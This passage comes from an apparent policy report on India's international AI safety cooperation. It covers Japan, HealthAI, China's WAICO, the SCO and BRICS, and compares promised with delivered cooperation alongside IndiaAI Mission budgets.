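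AIST is also the nearest thing to a link between India and Japan's safety institute, which a 2024 government strategy made Japan's central body for AI safety (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). The institute's September 2025 slides list AIST's guidelines for generative AI, work on international standards and evaluation platform among Japanese safety initiatives. But the memorandum is about building models, and there is no publicly known agreement between the Japanese institute and an Indian body. AIST would be a sensible starting point for one, because an Indian team that trained a model on AIST's supercomputer could ask colleagues there to help test it.

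The plan to bring 500 highly skilled Indian AI professionals to Japan by 2030 is mainly about jobs and research. Foreign ministers set the goal in January 2026, and the July statement mentions internships, employment and joint projects with Japanese companies. Some of the 500 may work on safety, but the leaders reserved no places for that work. The plan could make it harder for India to staff its own institute, which will need people with similar skills.

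Indian officials describe the July statement mainly in economic terms. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri called AI a "major sunrise sector" in relations with Japan, according to ANI's *India and Japan Deepen AI Cooperation Across the Full Tech Stack* (2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs listed the statement as the start of a research and development partnership. In Tokyo on 19 November, the two countries' foreign and defence ministers agreed to deepen cooperation on AI, among other subjects (Hindustan Times, *India-Japan 2+2 dialogue*, 2026). It is unclear whether they discussed evaluating models.

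### France, Singapore and Australia

The statement from the Paris summit, which France and India co-hosted, belongs at level 1 of the five-step scale. It is unclear whether the two countries have any joint research on trustworthy AI. In April 2026, however, France and Japan made AI safety one of three pillars of a joint statement and agreed to set up a high-level dialogue, according to *AI Diplomacy* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

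Singapore has more technical experience to offer, having handled Hindi in the Network's tests of AI agents. But its best documented recent project with India concerns scientific research rather than AI testing. The two countries and Canada chaired the New Delhi summit's working group on science, which set up a network of institutions that use AI in their research.

Singapore also runs an International Scientific Exchange for AI Safety. The first, in 2025, brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries and led to the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities. *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, does not name the 11 countries, so it is unclear from this source whether Indian experts attended. Singapore planned a second exchange for 2026, focused on AI agents. Indian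 researchers would have had good reason to attend because agents had performed badly in Telugu.

Australia's safety institute belongs to the Network and has a memorandum with its British counterpart, but it has no known agreement with an Indian body. When Modi visited Melbourne in July 2026, he and Prime Minister Albanese launched a partnership on cyber security, critical technologies and supply chains. The Lowy Institute's *An AI agenda for the India-Australia partnership*, a commentary published that September, argues that the relationship lacks the "machinery" for work on AI and points to Japan's regular dialogue with India as an example.

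The commentary is mostly about selling Australian data centre capacity to India, but it calls shared benchmarks for Indian and other languages the most valuable early project. India could supply the data and Australia could bring the results to the Network. Neither government is known to have taken up the idea.

The proposal is sound, but two of its assumptions are too favourable to it. It treats India's unfinished safety institute as already running. It also assumes that commercial developers have little reason to pay for such benchmarks, although 13 companies promised in New Delhi to improve multilingual testing. Companies will probably start with languages that have many paying customers, so public money would do the most good for the others.

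### How the HealthAI network is meant to work

Two organisations represent India in the HealthAI network: the National Institute for Research in Digital Health and Data Science, part of the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), and IndiaAI, which also houses the planned safety institute. They signed a three-way memorandum with HealthAI at MeitY's offices on 4 September 2025. Mona Duggal, who directs the research institute, and Kavita Bhatia, then IndiaAI's chief operating officer, took part in the ceremony, according to HealthAI (2025).

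Neither Indian body is a regulator, and the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, which regulates medical devices in India, did not sign. Britain joined through its medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, and Portugal through its equivalent. Other members, including Singapore and Brazil, joined through their health ministries. The network also accepts other public institutions with a mandate for governing health AI, so India's choice is within the rules.

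The Indian government announced that the partners would "share safety protocols and monitor AI performance in clinical settings" (Press Information Bureau (2025)). A new member of HealthAI's network first signs an agreement with terms for sharing data. HealthAI then reviews the country's rules, holds a workshop with local officials and writes a plan for training and technical support. The country then starts using the network's shared tools, according to HealthAI's *What is the GRN?*.

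A program that reads chest X-rays well in London could realistically miss tuberculosis in rural Bihar, because most health AI systems learn from data collected in high-income countries, as *Collaboration in Practice* (Magkilat, 2026) points out. Each country currently tends to keep its own records of such failures. Under the network's planned early warning system, Indian officials could report the problem, and regulators in Brazil or Zambia could check whether their own hospitals use the same program. A shared directory would help them by listing which AI products regulators have approved, and where.

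| Part of the network | Purpose | Known progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline review and workshop | Find gaps in a country's rules and plan training | Planned for all ten initial members in 2026; unclear whether India's has taken place |
| Global directory | Track approved AI health products across countries | Trial version built on US data in 2025; wider beta launch scheduled for 18 November 2026 |
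| Early warning system | Alert members to harm and emerging risks | In development; trials due to start in early 2027 |

HealthAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says construction of the early warning system will continue through 2026 and beta testing is due to begin in the first quarter of 2027, although HealthAI's website describes members as already taking part in it. So no Indian monitoring results can have gone through the finished system yet.

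The directory is further along. According to HealthAI's *Global Public Directory*, it began with data from the US Food and Drug Administration and added other countries' data as new authorities joined. The programme for HealthAI's London forum in November included a beta launch covering "selected" member countries (HealthAI). It is unclear whether India was one of them. An Indian entry would need approval data from the device regulator, so the two signatories would eventually have to involve that regulator.

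### What India has exchanged so far

The documented exchanges are about policy. Duggal and Abhishek Singh of MeitY gave keynotes at HealthAI's first global forum, in Nairobi in December 2025. HealthAI also compared India's health AI rules with those of seven other countries, and announced a panel on regulation as an official event before the New Delhi summit (HealthAI). This is level 2 cooperation. There is no public record of India and another member exchanging a safety protocol or a report of harm, although regulators might share either in confidence.

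HealthAI's chief executive, Ricardo Baptista Leite, calls the membership agreements "actionable commitments", not merely symbolic ones. The first workshop gives this claim some support. HealthAI staff spent two days in Lusaka in November 2025 with 15 participants, mainly from Zambia's health ministry and other health bodies. But HealthAI had only 18 staff in 2025, and planned to run workshops in every initial member country, build its tools and recruit five more members in 2026.

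India could contribute BODH, a platform for testing health AI on anonymised patient data, which its health minister launched in February 2026 (NDTV (2026)). IIT Kanpur developed it with the National Health Authority, according to KCDH-A's *A National Strategy Takes Shape* (2026). Three days after the launch, ICMR held a summit session on how AI medical devices should get from training to clinical evaluation. Britain's regulator has a scheme called the AI Airlock for trying out AI devices before hospitals use them widely. If the two countries tested the same diagnostic program on Indian and British patient data, they would have a joint test of the kind India's broader agreements have not yet produced, though of a medical device rather than a general-purpose model.

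### Why health may be easier

The HealthAI arrangement is easier to follow up than the statement with Japan because it names the bodies involved. A foreign regulator knows which Indian institute to call, and an Indian member of parliament knows whom to ask about progress. But naming bodies is not enough to ensure joint work, since the EU agreement also names them and no joint test is known to have followed.

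The subject matter probably makes more difference. A medical device has a manufacturer, an approved use and a group of patients, so officials can say fairly precisely what went wrong and who needs to know. A general-purpose model has so many uses that testers must first agree on which ones to examine. Medicine also has established procedures for reporting faulty products, which HealthAI can build on.

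Regulators also need the results to decide whether to approve a product, restrict it or take it off the market, and evidence from another country can improve that decision. India has no comparable approval process for general-purpose models, so a worrying test result might not lead to any official action, which weakens the incentive to pay for testing. In health, India has a regulator that makes these decisions, but has not yet brought it into the agreement.

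The network also has a potential conflict of interest. Its funders include governments, foundations, and companies that sell health products or computing services that support them, such as Merck KGaA, Johnson & Johnson and Amazon Web Services. Funders have an advisory council, whose chair is a non-voting member of HealthAI's board. Members will need to be confident that the network would issue a warning about a funder's product as quickly as any other.

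A larger gap is that the directory lists only approved products. Someone in a village with no doctor may ask a general chatbot about a child's fever, in Telugu or Hindi. However many people use the chatbot this way, it will not appear in the directory unless a regulator has approved it as a medical product.

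## India's distance from AI bodies led by China

India has no publicly known agreement with China on AI safety. It also did not join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China and 28 other countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Yet Indian and Chinese leaders have jointly endorsed several statements on the risks of AI, most recently in New Delhi, with India as host. India seems willing to discuss AI safety with China, but not to join an AI institution that China leads.

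### From principles to an organisation

China published its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, says in its summary *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that WAICO grew out of two of the initiative's principles. The first is that countries should respect one another's sovereignty over AI. The second is that they should develop AI under the UN as a public good, so that poorer countries don't fall further behind.

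In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on "capacity building", meaning help for countries that lack the skills, data or computing power to develop AI themselves. China then issued its own plan to supply developing countries with infrastructure and expertise.

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The conference also released an action plan, which Digital Watch reproduces in *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The plan's safety section calls for risk assessments, a system for testing AI and sharing information about threats. China was therefore offering cooperation on safety as well as technology and training.

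Before July 2026, no country had formally announced that it would join the organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The founders included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July and, with Dominica and Tanzania, brought the membership to 37.

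### What WAICO may do, and what it has done

WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. Any state can join. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups, so it could create a group on testing AI models without changing the founding agreement. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, lists technical standards among WAICO's main functions. SESEC's summary gives more detail on training and risk.

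| Subject | What WAICO may do | Publicly known results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI and reduce its risks | No test, testing method or report |
| Standards | Harmonise technical standards and help different AI systems work together | No standard |
| Training and research | Train staff, exchange policies and organise joint research | No course or project of its own |
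| Open-source AI | Support the joint development of freely available software and models | No release |

WAICO is less than five months old, so its empty results column is not surprising. It was still settling its leadership after the eight later members joined, and no appointments have become publicly known since. It may have begun internal work, but a government that joined in 2026 would have done so when WAICO had only plans.

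Some of the offers announced in Shanghai that week came from the Chinese government, which could deliver them with or without WAICO. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training opportunities over five years and promised 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning tool, according to Fortune (2026).

WAICO's power to harmonise standards could matter most to countries outside it. If its members agreed on how an AI agent must identify itself before it uses a bank's software, an Indian company selling agents in Indonesia or South Africa would have to follow rules that India had no part in writing. China has already moved in this direction. At the 2026 conference, it released an initiative on trust and interoperability between agents, according to the India's World explainer *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*. The American safety institute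 has a programme on nearly the same subject.

### India's conduct at each step

India has dealt with China's AI initiatives case by case. Many of the related texts come from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a ten-member Eurasian group that includes China, Russia, India and Pakistan, or from BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

| Step | What India did |
|---|---|
| China's governance initiative, 2023 | No public position known |
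| UN resolution on capacity building, July 2024 | Cast no vote, because the Assembly adopted it by consensus; unclear whether India co-sponsored it |
| BRICS leaders' statement on AI governance, July 2025 | Endorsed it |
| Chinese action plan and proposal for an organisation, July 2025 | Officials said they were open to dialogue but not membership |
| SCO's Tianjin Declaration, September 2025 | Endorsed it |
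| Separate SCO statement on AI, September 2025 | Not among the nine states named |
| Shanghai conference and founding of WAICO, July 2026 | Sent officials to the conference but did not sign |
| SCO summit in Bishkek, September 2026 | Attended; unclear whether it signed the memorandum on AI |
| BRICS New Delhi Declaration, September 2026 | Chaired the summit and endorsed the text |

A joint secretary led India's delegation to Shanghai, according to an explainer in India's World. Joint secretary is a senior civil-service grade but ranks well below a minister, while Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan sent deputy prime ministers. The explainer, which its publisher prepared with AI assistance, seems to be the only public source for the delegation's rank. If the rank is right, India wanted to hear what was on offer without suggesting that it might sign.

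India's World calls India the only founding BRICS member outside WAICO. This makes India sound more isolated within BRICS than it is, since Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which joined BRICS later, are also missing from WAICO's membership list. In the SCO, however, all nine of the other members have joined WAICO.

### Two SCO texts on the same day

SCO leaders adopted their main declaration in Tianjin, China, on 1 September 2025. They said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and that they were ready to work together to prevent risks and make the technology more secure, reliable, transparent and fair. They also backed a roadmap for AI cooperation agreed in Chengdu that June. LatestLY (2025) carried an agency report that presented this as India joining the other members to deepen cooperation on AI.

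The leaders also issued a separate statement on AI at the same meeting. The English translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* names nine member states but not India. The nine agreed to "strengthen coordination of development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards", promote investment in AI and create trustworthy systems.

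All nine later joined WAICO, so the SCO had already split over AI, with these nine members on one side and India on the other, ten months before WAICO existed. The two texts cover similar subjects, including risk, but the separate statement goes further on coordinating rules and standards, which is a plausible reason for India's absence. India has not publicly explained its choice, and it may instead have objected to the plans for investment through the SCO's banking consortium or to some other passage.

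India has withheld support from certain provisions of the SCO's final documents since 2018, as Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service notes in its account of the 2026 summit. The best-known example is China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, which India has repeatedly declined to endorse.

After Tianjin, a report that SCO "member states" signed a document is not enough to show that India did, so it is unclear whether India signed the AI memorandum at the Bishkek summit. *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security* (CADE, 2026) reports that SCO members signed the memorandum, on AI cooperation, on 1 September 2026 and adopted a plan for regional data centres. They also called for safe and responsible use of AI, and wanted to prevent its use to threaten national security or territorial integrity. Prime Minister Narendra Modi attended. The Indian account (PMINDIA,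 2026) reports that the summit adopted four memoranda but does not give their subjects. None of the Indian contributions it lists, which include English as an official SCO language and a forum for young scientists, concerns AI.

### BRICS under an Indian chair

India had more control over the text at BRICS, which it chaired in 2026. It hosted that year's summit in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September. At the July 2025 summit in Brazil, India had already endorsed the group's statement on AI governance, which Modi called a "positive step", according to PMINDIA. Leaders said in the statement that every country has the right to develop and benefit from AI, whatever its level of economic development.

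The New Delhi Declaration covers AI in several places. Leaders wanted international cooperation to make AI resources easier to obtain, promote trustworthy technology and reduce risks, according to webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation on growth* (2026). They committed themselves to carrying out the 2025 statement. They also dealt with AI in particular fields:

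- In finance, they welcomed the exchange of experience on AI and cybersecurity, and supported annual cyber exercises.
- On intellectual property, they wanted fair payment for people whose work developers use to train AI.
- On culture, they recognised that AI models can misrepresent knowledge and heritage that their training data covers poorly.
- In education and health, they encouraged safe and ethical use, and the use of AI to prepare for health emergencies.

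The cyber exercises come closest to technical cooperation, because they require people in several countries to practise together. But they are meant to protect financial systems, and nothing in the reported text provides for testing AI models. Most of the declaration's AI content consists of shared principles (level 1 on the five-step scale), with some exchange of information.

The point about culture could support a more technical project, in which BRICS members write a shared test for models that misrepresent their traditions. A model that misrepresents an Indian tradition may also misrepresent an Ethiopian or Brazilian one, for similar reasons. No such project is publicly known.

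At the summit, Xi proposed a BRICS community for open-source AI and invited members to join WAICO, according to the Japan Times report summarised in BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*. The declaration did not explicitly endorse either idea. Leaders congratulated India on its AI summit in February and "acknowledged" the Shanghai conference, which had opened the day after WAICO's founding agreement was signed. The Chinese state news agency's report, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026), edited by Zhang, has one sentence on AI, about economic opportunities, and does not mention WAICO, though a Chinese agency would have had good reason to report an endorsement.

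India probably used its position as BRICS chair to keep WAICO out of the text, since the host oversees the drafting and BRICS works by consensus. Seven BRICS members had joined WAICO by then, but the UAE and Egypt had not, so India may not have been the only member with reservations. The negotiating record is not public.

### Why India stayed out

The Indian government has not publicly explained why it did not sign in July 2026. The closest thing to an official explanation came nearly a year earlier, shortly before the Tianjin summit. Unnamed officials told the Economic Times that India was open to deeper dialogue on AI governance and could accept SCO language welcoming the Chinese proposal, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body*. One official called India's response "calibrated". Another said India could press for international norms without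 joining the organisation.

Neither official criticised China or WAICO's aims in the published remarks. They said India preferred to work through several forums and keep its options open. Any more specific reasons are analysts' inferences. The officials' remarks show that India was already leaning against membership by August 2025, so later events may have strengthened the decision but could not have caused it.

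Mistrust of China is a possible explanation for this distance, and it fits the timing. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly clash on their Himalayan border in June 2020, and within weeks India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps on security grounds. India's World attributes the decision on WAICO to wider concern about Chinese influence in critical technologies and to the state of India-China relations.

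But relations had improved by the time of the Tianjin summit. Modi's visit was his first to China in seven years, and *Shanghai Cooperation Organisation Summit in China Consolidates the Anti-West Bloc*, from the Polish research institute PISM, describes relations as having normalised. India still kept its distance from the proposed organisation. A narrow worry about technical standards and dependence on Chinese systems explains this better than a general quarrel with China, because India was repairing ties at the time and sat with China in both the SCO and BRICS. That worry also fits India's absence from the separate SCO statement.

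Indian companies use Chinese models despite this worry. Some start-ups build a product on an American model and then switch to a cheaper Chinese one, according to India's World. The government can refuse to sign an agreement more easily than it can tell companies to pay more for their models.

Pakistan's membership is a weaker explanation for India staying out. No country had formally announced membership when Indian officials signalled that they would not join, and India has shared the SCO with Pakistan since 2017. Still, an Indian government would dislike joining a body that its rival had helped to found. Geo News' *Pakistan joins global AI cooperation body as founding member* (2026) reported that Pakistan's deputy prime minister signed the agreement in Shanghai. Pakistan's membership may matter more if India later seeks observer status, because Pakistan could have a say in whether the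 Council grants it.

Ties with Washington became more important over time. In August 2025, India was in a bitter tariff dispute with the United States, so a wish for American approval is unlikely to explain why it would refuse a Chinese offer. By July 2026, India had joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain grouping, and wanted American chips. None of the ten governments that signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration that November belongs to WAICO. India may have made its own decision in 2025 and later gained another reason not to reconsider.

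But membership of a Chinese-led body doesn't rule out technical work with American institutions. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the Network of safety institutes, where it works with the American and British institutes. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and GPAI. There is no public sign that any of these countries has lost its place in the Network or GPAI, though WAICO is young and the United States may still object. India could also lose more than Kenya by joining WAICO, because it is seeking more American technology.

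**India's claim to speak for developing countries** would have been hard to reconcile with joining WAICO. SESEC describes WAICO as a counterpart to GPAI for developing countries, and India had pursued much the same aims during its year as GPAI's chair. India was also preparing its own summit for February 2026, which the officials who spoke in August 2025 cited as part of its effort to shape global standards. As host it could set the agenda, whereas in WAICO it would have been one of many members of an organisation based in Shanghai.

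India has less to offer than China, which may make it more protective of the role. According to India's World, the Indian government spent ₹3.79 billion of the ₹20 billion allocated to AI for the year to March 2026. Its Trusted AI Commons is a repository that depends on tools others contribute. A ministry in Zambia or Laos that needs trained staff this year may find the courses China offers more useful, whatever it thinks of Chinese leadership.

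**A preference for the UN** comes closest to India's stated policy on AI governance. Kirti Vardhan Singh expressed this preference in Geneva shortly before WAICO was founded. In *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), published by El Ciudadano, BRICS leaders also affirmed the UN's central role in the international system.

But India's preference for the UN cannot by itself explain much of its distance from WAICO. WAICO's founding agreement commits it to the principles of the UN Charter, and supporting the UN's work on AI is one of its three priorities. Guterres also attended the signing, so it is hard to portray the organisation as hostile to the UN. India has also helped found GPAI and joined Pax Silica, neither of which is a UN body. Indian officials can sincerely prefer the UN and still judge other organisations by who leads them.

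The most convincing explanation is that India is concerned about Chinese influence over standards and wants to lead. Both motives predate August 2025, and both explain why India accepts general language in the SCO and BRICS but avoids the China-led institution itself. Pakistan's membership and the American partnership probably strengthened an existing preference.

### Does absence cost India influence?

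In *The geopolitics of AI* (The Week, 2026), Manoj P V, a senior fellow at CPPR, argues that India risks isolation because many of its BRICS partners have joined WAICO and will help shape its norms. He considers India too passive in forming technology alliances and warns that this could marginalize it even if it develops capable systems at home.

His argument is strongest on timing. Founding members choose the first leaders and working groups and write the early drafts. A country that joins later usually has to accept those choices or spend years trying to change them. India has already faced this problem with the Network, where member institutes wrote down common testing practices without it.

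China will also have several chances to bring WAICO into groups where India is a member. At Bishkek, the President of Uzbekistan proposed that the SCO be among WAICO's first partners. Pakistan chairs the SCO until 2027, and China takes over the BRICS chair in 2027. India can withhold its support from any text, but the Tianjin statement suggests that other members can go ahead without India. By staying outside WAICO, India may therefore have to deal with WAICO's decisions in groups where most other members have already agreed to them.

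India's defenders can reply that there is little to influence yet. WAICO has published no standards, and any state can join later, so India loses very little by waiting until the working groups start. Joining would also benefit China, because WAICO could more easily present itself as speaking for developing countries with the world's most populous country as a member. India would be giving WAICO that standing before knowing how the Council takes decisions.

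It is also unclear how much any member can change. Writing in India's World, Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes China's approach as "selective shaping", in which it concentrates on standards, training and coalition-building, where it has advantages over its rivals. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will allow real variety or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. If China dominates the drafting, an Indian delegate might achieve little. But a bloc that included India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa would be harder to ignore, and India's absence weakens such a bloc.

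For now the reply is stronger, because India has lost no known vote, standard or piece of research. That could change quickly once WAICO starts writing technical rules. Observer status would then be a sensible compromise, since Indian experts could see drafts without their government endorsing the organisation. WAICO has not published the rules that will determine whether observers can speak or comment on texts.

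### Safety science or Chinese leadership?

India has shown little reluctance to discuss the science of AI with Chinese experts. Balaraman Ravindran sits with a professor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences on the panel that advises the International AI Safety Report, and China endorsed India's summit declaration in February. In June 2026, India's national science academy convened the academies of ten countries, including China, in an online forum to draft a joint declaration on responsible AI, according to webindia123's *INSA convenes BRICS Science Academies Forum on AI for sustainable development* (2026). The academies focused on sustainable development, so the forum is better evidence of scientific contact than of work on dangerous capabilities.

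In these settings, Indian and Chinese experts meet in a body that India convenes or that neither government controls. India has distanced itself when China hosted the headquarters, or when the text involved closer coordination of rules and standards. India's objection therefore seems to be to Chinese leadership.

The evidence is less clear on hands-on safety work. India is not known to have tested a model jointly with China, but it has not done so with the United States or Britain either. Its unfinished safety institute would limit a partnership with any of them, so the lack of a joint test can't be attributed to mistrust of China.

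Even outside WAICO, India needs to understand Chinese models. If an Indian start-up builds a financial assistant on a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba, its customers depend on how well that model resists fraud in Hindi or Telugu. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation warns in India's World that foreign suppliers, American or Chinese, can cut off access overnight. This is true of services that run on the supplier's computers. The risk is smaller with open-weight models, which a company can download and keep, although the developer could still stop releasing new versions.

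Open weights make testing easier too. Indian evaluators could run the Network's published fraud prompts on a Chinese model without asking Beijing, joining WAICO or negotiating a memorandum. They would miss what only the developer knows, such as how it trained the model and which faults it has already found.

Indian evaluators would need some contact with Chinese developers or officials to report a dangerous fault in a widely used Chinese model and ask for a correction, but that contact could be narrow. The United States agreed on a channel with China for AI safety and incidents in September 2026, while competing with it over chips and standards. A similar channel between India and China would serve this purpose without requiring India to accept China's leadership.

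## Announced and delivered cooperation compared

Across all these channels, India has usually kept promises that needed only a signature or a meeting. India and its partners have kept promises of joint technical work much less often, and no joint model test by India and another government is publicly known. The comparison below uses the same five-step scale: (1) shared principles, (2) dialogue, (3) joint research, reports or tools, (4) joint testing and (5) standing work between institutes.

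### What counts as delivered

In their review of iCET, the US–India technology initiative, Chaudhuri and Bhandari distinguished outcomes that anyone can check against the original promise from areas where they could only judge "momentum". They admitted that readers had no way to test those judgements. The rules below count only checkable outcomes.

- The promise must concern technical work on AI safety, or principles and talks that could lead to it. This leaves out the US–India roadmap on AI infrastructure and the EU–India supercomputing project.
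- Each level needs its own kind of evidence. Level 1 needs a text that India endorsed, and level 2 a dated meeting or a named channel. Level 3 needs a report, a tool or a funded project. Level 4 needs a published account of a test, and level 5 needs continuing work at two named institutes.
- Repeating a promise does not deliver it. A budget or a named host shows preparation, which is worth recording but is not yet a result.
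- "None" means no public evidence by early December 2026. The work may still exist.

Under these rules, the table credits work to a promise it matches, but a match doesn't show that the promise caused the work. Officials designed iCET partly to revive stalled agreements, so Chaudhuri and Bhandari credited the initiative with some deals that were older than it, but they could not say what would have happened without it. The EU–India research call on robust AI matched a promise made by the council, but the call's text did not mention the council, so it is also unclear whether the promise led to the call.

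The UK–India Joint Centre for AI shows how the rules work. The two governments first promised a centre for responsible AI in July 2024. Joint research is level 3, so the centre needs at least one report, tool or funded project to count as delivered. In October 2025 the prime ministers welcomed its "establishment", which under the rules only repeats the promise. *India–UK Technology Security Initiative (TSI)*, a survey by Kaushik for the New Delhi think tank IMPRI, listed the centre in mid-2026 as "operational since October 2025". But that is the month of the announcement, and the survey names no host, budget or project. Three of the four sources credited for its status table predate the announcement, two from 2024 and one from May 2025. The centre's result is therefore "none". A named host would improve the evidence, and a first joint project would raise the result to level 3.

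A report that India co-signed is harder to classify. In February 2025 the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published an analysis of AI risks that recommends judging AI systems and their supply chains by the cyber risks they carry. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, was one of the foreign signatories, according to evidence given to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. A joint report would normally be level 3, but this one counts as level 1 because a signature doesn't show whether CERT-In did any of the work.

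### The channels compared

| Partner or forum | Main promise | Date | Level promised | Level shown | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Principles on trustworthy AI | Nov 2023–Feb 2026 | 1 | 1 | Endorsed texts |
| International AI Safety Report | Expert advice on drafts | Nov 2023 | 3 | 3 | Publications, named adviser |
| The Network | No Indian promise known | – | – | – | – |
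| GPAI | SAFE project | Dec 2023 | 3 | 3 | Publications; Indian role unclear |
| New Delhi summit | Trusted AI Commons | Feb 2026 | 3 | 1 | Endorsements, later statement |
| United States | Common standards and benchmarks | Jan 2023 | 3 | None | Later statements only |
| Pax Silica | Group on AI security | Nov 2026 | 2 | None yet | Founding text only |
| United Kingdom | Conference on AI bias | Jul 2024 | 2 | 2 | Dated event on AI generally |
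| United Kingdom | Bias challenges and platform | Jul 2024 | 3 | None | None known |
| United Kingdom | Joint AI centre | Jul 2024 | 3 | None | Later statement only |
| European Union | Exploring trustworthy AI | May 2023 | 2 | 3 | Funded project; Indian partner left |
| European Union | Tools for responsible AI | Feb 2025 | 3 | None | None known |
| European Union | Safety testing and evaluation | Jan 2026 | 4 | None | Named bodies only |
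| Japan | Model evaluation and benchmarks | Jul 2026 | 3 | None yet | Original statement only |
| France | No earlier promise known | Feb 2025 | – | 1 | Co-signed report |
| HealthAI | Shared protocols and monitoring | Sep 2025 | 3 | 2 | Named bodies, meetings |
| Singapore, Australia | No bilateral safety promise known | – | – | – | – |
| SCO and BRICS | Cooperation on AI risks | 2025–26 | 1 | 1 | Joint texts |

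Four of the five promises at levels 1 and 2 reached the level promised, compared with only two of the ten at level 3 or above. The exception at the lower levels is the Pax Silica group, which ten governments proposed less than three weeks before the cut-off. Dividing up the promises differently might change the totals but probably would not reverse the pattern.

Foreign staff ran both of the successes at level 3. British officials provide most of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, and GPAI's Tokyo centre managed the SAFE project. The EU ran the research competition that went further than the 2023 promise. India could take part in all three by supplying an expert, a vote or a university partner, whereas the UK centre or a testing partnership would require it to set up an organisation of its own.

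India and its partners have also promised very little at the top of the scale. Only the EU agreement covers testing, and none of the agreements provides for standing work between safety institutes. India's IT ministry told the parliamentary committee that the country's institute would form partnerships with foreign ones to "co-design" best practices and work towards common safety standards, but the ministry named no partner and gave no date.

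### Money and staff

A shortage of staff and money at India's safety institute would explain much of this, and the IndiaAI Mission's budget, shown below in crore rupees, partly supports that explanation.

| Financial year | First budget | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | About 379 |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | – | – |

Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget* gives the first year's budget and its revision. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) gives the first year's spending and the later budgets, and India's World reports the second year's spending. Even if officials spend the whole 2026–27 budget, the mission will have used only about 13 per cent of its ₹10,371.92 crore after three of its five years.

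The ministry evidently had trouble spending the money it already had. Jindal Global University's *Union Budget 2026-27* attributes the latest cut to the ministry's "limited absorption capacity" and its past record. A larger allocation for safety might therefore achieve little unless the ministry also hires people and pays for projects faster.

Dividing the five-year allocation for the mission's Safe & Trusted AI pillar among its 13 projects would give each less than ₹1.6 crore and leave nothing for officials to work with foreign institutes. The government spent ₹65 crore on the New Delhi summit, according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*. The six-day summit served many purposes besides safety, but a country that can pay for it can also afford a small testing team. It is unclear how much of the pillar's money officials have spent.

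Computing power is not the main constraint. By the committee's March 2026 report, the mission had made 38,231 AI processors available to Indian users at subsidised rates. In early 2025 the more capable ones cost about ₹150 an hour on average, before the subsidy. At that price, a test needing 10,000 processor-hours would cost ₹15 lakh (1.5 million rupees), less than 1 per cent of the safety pillar's allocation.

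India also has researchers willing to do the work. The pillar's first call for projects drew more than 2,000 responses, from which officials chose eight, and the second drew 420 applications, though many of these submissions may have been weak. But India lacks people whose main job is testing. Ravindran and Joshi wrote in September 2026 that the country still needed an "operational layer of experts" to measure, monitor and inspect AI systems independently. As the main author of India's guidelines, Ravindran has little reason to exaggerate the gap.

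This explanation best fits the EU agreement on testing, which depends directly on the Indian institute. It fits the US-India promise of common benchmarks less well, because the two governments made that promise two years before India announced an institute and could have given the work to existing bodies. India's national standards body, for example, has an AI committee that has adopted an international technical report on AI ethics as an Indian standard. The explanation also fits the UK centre poorly, since the universities behind the idea already had researchers. Australia's memorandum with Britain also suggests that an unfinished institute is not a complete barrier.

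### India's position and priorities

India has no frontier AI developer, which may explain why it has no known agreement like the one between Britain and the United States to develop tests for the most advanced models. But this can't explain the lack of simpler joint tests, since Kenya has no frontier developer either and still takes part in the Network's exercises.

A country that mostly uses foreign models still has its own reasons to test them. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) quotes two people in the industry who disagree about regulation but both support testing. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured wants a regulator that can delay the release of unsafe models, and tests that cover Indian languages, accents, castes, religions and differences in income. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, thinks a general AI law would burden start-ups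 but considers independent testing the immediate priority. Padmanabhuni has a commercial interest in more testing, but his point about Indian conditions matches what the Network found in Telugu.

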